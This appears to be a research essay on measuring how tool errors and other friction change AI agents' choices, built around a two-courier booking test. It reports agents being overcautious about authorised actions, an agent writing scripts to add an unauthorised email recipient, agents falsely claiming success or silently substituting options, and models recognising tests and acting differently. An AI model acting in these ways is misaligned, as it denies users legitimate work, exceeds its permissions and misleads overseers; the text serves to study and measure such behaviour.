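A loss of context can have a similar effect even if the permissions stay the same. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) cites an OpenAI report from October about an agent whose context was reset during a task. The agent turned to an unrelated email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Zava recommends treating the first turn after a reset as a new session, and reloading the task and its permitted scope before the agent uses another tool.

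Fresh authorisation has drawbacks too. Someone has to define what counts as a material change, and each check interrupts the work. Agents can also be too cautious about actions they are allowed to take. *SudoBench* (2026) pairs an authorised request with an unauthorised one, and in up to 48.4% of pairs in one group of tasks, the models carried out neither. The safeguards it tested reduced unauthorised actions but did not make models more likely to carry out authorised ones. Models held back mostly when the request involved sensitive material, such as personnel or financial records.

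A reasonable compromise is to let an agent work around a fault without asking if the workaround uses only the access it received for the task. It should ask first if the workaround needs a new credential, account or payment, or if the obstacle might be a refusal. Under this rule, the agent can search its user's email for a graduation date but has to ask the manager before opening the old salary file.

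When a tool refuses a request, it could help the agent direct its user to the right person by naming the limit and who can lift it, instead of returning only "permission denied". GitHub Next already recommends detailed explanations for invalid requests so that agents can correct them. In the coding test with a forbidden service, the agent reported the barrier in every run when a short note explained it.

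## How to test whether friction changed the agent's choice

In most of the cases so far, it is hard to tell whether friction caused the agent to switch and whether switching was a mistake. A researcher can largely answer both questions with a fairly simple test that gives an agent two routes to a goal and makes only the better one harder to use.

### Two routes to one goal

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a parcel as soon as possible. Two couriers charge the same price, but one delivers the next day and the other in three days. With either courier, the agent has to look up collection times and then make a booking. The intended action is to book the next-day courier.

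The researcher runs the task twice. In one run, every call works. In the other, the agent's first lookup of the next-day courier's collection times returns "503 Service Unavailable", and any later lookup works. A lookup changes nothing, so the agent can repeat it without risking a double booking.

Runs without friction are essential because they show how often agents make the same choice anyway. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, agents gave a plausible answer without proper evidence from their tools in 27 of 450 runs with faults. They did the same in 21 of 450 runs where the fault-injection software passed every call through unchanged, and in 16 of 450 runs without that software.

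The researcher also has to rule out a preference for a particular name or position. In his experiment with two tools, Nakayashiki invented the tools' names and listed the better tool first in half of the tasks. The courier test should use the same controls, and each courier should be faster in half of the tasks.

The agent should make the booking itself, because its choice in theory is a poor guide to what it does. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both judging and acting. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, was right in 97.7% of cases when it only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead. It succeeded in 60.3% of the tasks where it had to gather the evidence and take a single action. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much worse the agent is at acting than judging.

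If next-day bookings fall when the lookup fails, the error changed the agent's choices. To find out why, the researcher can add further versions of the task, called arms:

| Arm | What the agent meets |
|---|---|
| Reversed | The same error, but on the three-day courier |
| Permanent fault | The same error on every lookup of the next-day courier |
| True warning | A working lookup, with an accurate warning that next-day deliveries are running three days late |
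| Harmless warning | A working lookup, with a notice that the lookup tool will get a new version next year |
| Unfamiliar wording | "The collections desk cannot take requests at the moment" in place of the usual error |
| Delay | A working lookup that takes 30 seconds |
| Confirmation | A request for the user's approval of the next-day booking, which the user always grants |

In the reversed arm, an agent that goes straight to the next-day courier never encounters the error. So the researcher can add tasks in which both couriers take two days, and test whether an error on either one makes the agent switch to the other.

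A delay may have no effect, because a model reads text and cannot feel time passing, so the tool result should include how long the lookup took. In the confirmation arm, the agent has to know that the user is available, since it would be sensible to avoid a request that nobody will answer. This arm would also provide the test missing from the studies of permissions.

A test needs both temporary and permanent faults, as in the ToolMaze benchmark. *When Tools Fail* (2026) describes a ToolMaze task with a temporary fault in which one model retried the tool and finished, while another skipped the tool and left out required steps. If the benchmark had included only permanent faults, skipping the tool would have looked like good judgement.

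### What to measure

The researcher should decide before the first run what counts as taking the intended action. Here it is a completed booking with the next-day courier. Choice shift then measures how much less often the agent makes that booking, and four other measures help to interpret the change:

- Value lost to the user is the average value of the results without friction minus the average with friction, after deducting the price of any retries.
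- Retries before switching is the number of times the agent repeats the failed lookup before it turns to the other courier.
- Return to the intended action is how often the agent goes back to the next-day courier for a later parcel, once the fault has cleared.
- Disclosure is the share of substitutions in which the agent tells the user what it dropped and why.

Retries are easiest to count in the arm with the permanent fault, because in the basic test the first retry succeeds. Some agents will keep retrying until they run out of steps and never switch. The researcher should report these agents separately, since leaving them out would make agents look less persistent than they are.

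To measure return, the researcher can give the agent a second parcel in the same conversation, and another in a new session where it has only its own notes. The notes can strongly affect the agent's choice, as the lessons did in Nakayashiki's experiment, and so can the instructions for writing them. Models chose the worse tool after a chance failure 11.6% of the time, but this fell to 7.5% when they were instructed to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. It fell to 3.1% when they had a single set of instructions for successes and failures, which also allowed them to conclude that nothing needed to change.

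A reply such as "I booked three-day delivery because the next-day courier's lookup failed, and I did not try it again" should count as disclosure, but "Your parcel is booked" should not. *Failure-Transparent Agents* used a similar check, in which people compared 3,600 final replies with the tool failure the model had seen. With ordinary instructions, models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of replies. An instruction to be open about failures cut this to 9.3%, and the template with four required fields cut it to 0.8%. The models had no second tool, so these figures may not apply when an agent can switch to another option. A model that honestly reports a blocked task may still fail to mention a courier it dropped.

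### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose a researcher runs 200 different parcel tasks, each once without friction and once with it. The agent books the next-day courier 180 times without friction and 120 times with it. These invented results break down as follows:

| | Next-day with friction | Three-day with friction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-day without friction | 110 | 70 | 180 |
| Three-day without friction | 10 | 10 | 20 |
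| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The share of tasks in which the agent chose the intended action fell from 90% to 60%, a choice shift of −30 points. The agent switched away from the next-day courier in 70 tasks and towards it in 10.

McNemar's test is a standard way to check whether chance could explain such a result. It ignores the 120 tasks where the agent chose the same courier both times. If friction had no effect, each of the other 80 tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss, so about 40 should go each way. The test statistic measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

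(70 − 10)² / (70 + 10) = 60² / 80 = 45

Chance alone produces a statistic above 3.84 about one time in 20. A split at least as uneven as 70 to 10 would come up less than once in 100 billion sets of 80 coin tosses. The 95% confidence interval for the choice shift runs from about −22 to −38 points, and even a 22-point drop is large.

The test shows that the agent books the next-day courier less often with friction, but it can't identify the tasks in which the error made the difference. We therefore can't say that friction changed the agent's choice in exactly 70 tasks. An agent that chose at random each time, with a 90% chance of booking the next-day courier without friction and a 60% chance with it, would produce almost the same pattern, switching away in about 72 tasks and back in about 12.

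The test also assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. If the researcher ran 40 tasks five times each, the evidence would look stronger than it is, because one odd task could produce five similar results. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* used McNemar's test on 225 pairs per model, drawn from 25 tasks. Faults lowered the completion rate by 5.8 points for the larger model and 3.6 for the smaller one, with *p*-values of 0.015 and 0.039. Since each task appears in nine pairs, both *p*-values may be too low. The 2.2-point difference between the two drops could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that faults affected the larger model more.

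To find the value lost, suppose next-day delivery is worth 10 to the user, three-day delivery is worth 4, and each retry subtracts 1. Without friction, the average value is 9.4. With friction, it is 7.0, if the agent needed one retry for each next-day booking and made none before switching to three-day delivery. An agent that always retried would have averaged 8.5. The fault itself therefore accounts for 0.9 of the 2.4 lost, and the agent's failure to retry accounts for the other 1.5.

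### When the shift is a mistake

The −30 points show that friction changed the agent's choices, but some of the switches may have been sensible. The further arms would have to produce the following results to support calling the shift a mistake:

| Arm | Result that points to a mistake |
|---|---|
| Reversed | Next-day bookings hold steady or rise, so errors do not simply disrupt the agent |
| Permanent fault | The agent usually switches without a second lookup, so it never learns which kind of fault it faces |
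| True and harmless warnings | The harmless warning reduces next-day bookings nearly as much as the true one |
| Unfamiliar wording | The shift is much larger or smaller, although the meaning is the same |
| Delay | Next-day bookings barely change, so the agent is not switching to save time |
| Confirmation | Next-day bookings fall, although the agent knows the user is there to approve them |

The number of retries matters most, because repeating the lookup takes little effort and would have worked. The wording and delay arms mainly help explain why the agent switched. The confirmation arm tests a different kind of friction, so an agent could do well there and still give up too early after an error.

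If the fault does not always clear, part of the shift is unavoidable. Suppose the fault was permanent in 40 of the 200 tasks, and that without friction the agent had booked the next-day courier in 36 of those 40. With the fault, it could not have made those 36 bookings however many times it retried. They account for 18 points of the 30-point shift, so only the other 12 points could be a mistake.

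With the control and the basic test, the seven arms add up to 1,800 runs per model. This need not be expensive if each run is short. Nakayashiki made about 124,000 model requests for $543, although his models only named a tool without using it.

### Finding substitutions in ordinary use

When an agent is doing real work, there is usually no second run without the error to compare against. The simplest method is to search the trajectories for a tool error followed by a call to a different tool, with no later successful call to the tool that failed. A program can find this pattern in the logs, and a person can then review those runs.

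Many of the runs that such a search flags will be harmless. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested software that adds a notice to suspicious tool results, listing tools the agent could use to recover. After a notice, agents switched to a listed tool in 48.6% of cases, called another tool in 33.5%, retried in 14.0% and made no further calls in 3.9%. A search would flag most of these runs, but the notice had recommended switching to a listed tool, and success rose from 10.9% to 28.1% with the notices.

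The search also misses an agent that avoids the better tool from the start, perhaps because of an error in an earlier session. Rates from one kind of work are a poor baseline for another. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* found that the mix of tool-use problems varied with the model, programming language and task difficulty.

A more reliable method is to return to the point of failure and replay the run with the error removed. For the parcel task, the steps would be:

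1. Restore the conversation and the tools to their state just before the failed lookup.
2. Return the collection times in place of the error, and let the agent continue.
3. Repeat this several times, because the agent may choose differently each time.
4. Do the same number of replays with the original error left in place.
5. Compare how often the agent books the next-day courier in the two sets.

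If the agent takes the intended action in 18 of 20 replays without the error and 8 of 20 with it, the error lowered the chance of that action by roughly 50 percentage points in that situation. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) used a similar method for search agents. It removed one document from a list of results and replayed the run from there, so any systematic change came from the missing document.

The replays with the error left in place are necessary because the original run may have been a fluke. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, replayed agents' recorded actions five times from a chosen point. They excluded 40 of 143 runs because the original success or failure recurred in fewer than four of the five replays. When they tested whether a different action would rescue a failed run, they subtracted the success rate of replays that kept the original action.

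Restoring the exact state is difficult because the saved files can omit information that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states from a benchmark whose tools failed at random, then restored them and repeated a fixed series of actions. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Five restored copies always agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Once the researchers also saved that position, every restored run matched the original.

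Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn against editing the history when an error has changed the outside world. If a failed booking left a half-finished order behind, deleting the error message would put the agent in a situation that could never have occurred. The replay should instead start before the booking attempt.

Two replays can diverge quickly, so comparing their final choices is better than comparing their individual steps. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs. On live websites, a researcher may not be able to restore the earlier state.

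Comparing the agent's final report with the record is easier, and it is the best way to find silent substitutions. A program can list the failed calls and completed bookings and check whether the report mentions the next-day courier. Lin and colleagues use fixed rules to check what an agent had established before it acted. For example, reading the amount of one charge does not count as evidence about another, even if the amounts are equal. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, a one-sentence prompt instruction on how to report a failure cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten and left a marker in the answer that a simple text search could find.

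### Noise, recognised tests and grading errors

Agents can act differently in two identical runs, as they did in the fault-free runs in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Researchers should therefore run the version without friction twice, to see how often the agent's choice changes even when nothing else does. Deterministic decoding, which Woo and colleagues used, removes this variation but shows only one of the replies an agent might give.

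Random variation also makes real effects harder to find. In simulations for an experiment with 256 tasks, Nakayashiki detected a true effect of 10 points 96.8% of the time when the model's answers otherwise varied in 2% of cases, but only 56.3% of the time when they varied in 10%. Testing many arms increases the risk of false positives. Seven arms and five models give 35 comparisons, so one or two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if friction had no effect. The researcher should name the main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple comparisons.

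An agent might also behave differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. In random pairs of one test and one real conversation, the models rated the test as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models did better within each closed-model family. The benchmark measures how well models recognise tests when asked, not how often they think about being tested during a task.

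Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model noted that it was probably in a test and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on open models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case where an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to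 recognise the test.

The main danger in the courier test is that an artificial-looking error makes the agent suspect a test only in the run with friction. The measured change in its choice would then include the effect of that suspicion. Copying error messages from real services would help, and the researcher could ask another model which transcripts look like tests. If it picks the runs with friction more often, the error messages need to be more realistic. Researchers should also keep any label that marks an injected fault out of the text the agent reads.

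Language models that grade the results make mistakes too. In *ShellBench* (2026), people confirmed 186 of a model grader's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Suppose a grader with those error rates finds that the agent disclosed 28 of 70 substitutions, or 40%. It would be wrong about roughly 2 of those 28 and 8 of the other 42, so the true figure would be close to 50%.

Graders do better with narrow questions. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a model agreed with a person on 96% of 941 specific decisions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement on checks such as whether an agent had read a file, but graders struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* originally asked its grader to sort agents' reactions to a fault into three categories. Agreement with a person was only 0.47 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect),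 and rose to 0.69 with only two categories.

The courier test needs a grader only for disclosure, because the logs record the bookings and retries. The grader should answer a short question, such as whether the message mentions that the next-day lookup failed. People should check a sample of both its passes and fails.

### Why an agent's own reasons are not enough

Asking an agent why it switched may not be enough, because its choices can change without the change appearing in its explanations. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) studied this in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, because your bid affects whether you win but not the price. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a short plan before each bid.

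The researchers added different texts to the rules. The table gives the average distance between the agents' bids and the best bid, and the share of plans that contained the language each text was meant to encourage.

| Text added to the rules | Average error in bids | Plans with the relevant language |
|---|---|---|
| A bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 → $1.95 | 0% → 0% |
| Description of the possible outcomes | $3.20 → $1.29 | 33.0% → 32.7% |
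| Instruction to consider the worst case | $3.24 → $3.07 | 2% → 43% |

The first two texts improved the bids, but the agents' plans showed no more signs of understanding than before. The third changed the plans a great deal but had no clear effect on the bids, so anyone judging the texts by the agents' explanations would have wrongly chosen the third.

A clearer interface also moved average bids closer to the best bid in all four models. With this interface, the price rose step by step and each agent only had to decide whether to stay in.

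Zhu and colleagues searched the plans for keywords, so they may have missed ideas that an agent put in other words. The first two improvements are also not quite significant at the 5% level after a correction for all 20 texts they tested. When an agent named an amount in its plan, it nearly always bid that amount. A plan can therefore be a good guide to what the agent will do next but reveal little about why a new text changed its bids.

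An agent that switches couriers may write that the next-day courier was unavailable, which is true but doesn't explain why the agent didn't try again. Another agent may write that the three-day courier is more reliable. If it gives that reason only in runs with an error, the error probably influenced the choice, even though the agent never mentions it. The researcher can test the stated reason by giving both couriers the same reliability record. If the agent still switches after an error, concern about reliability was at most part of the reason.
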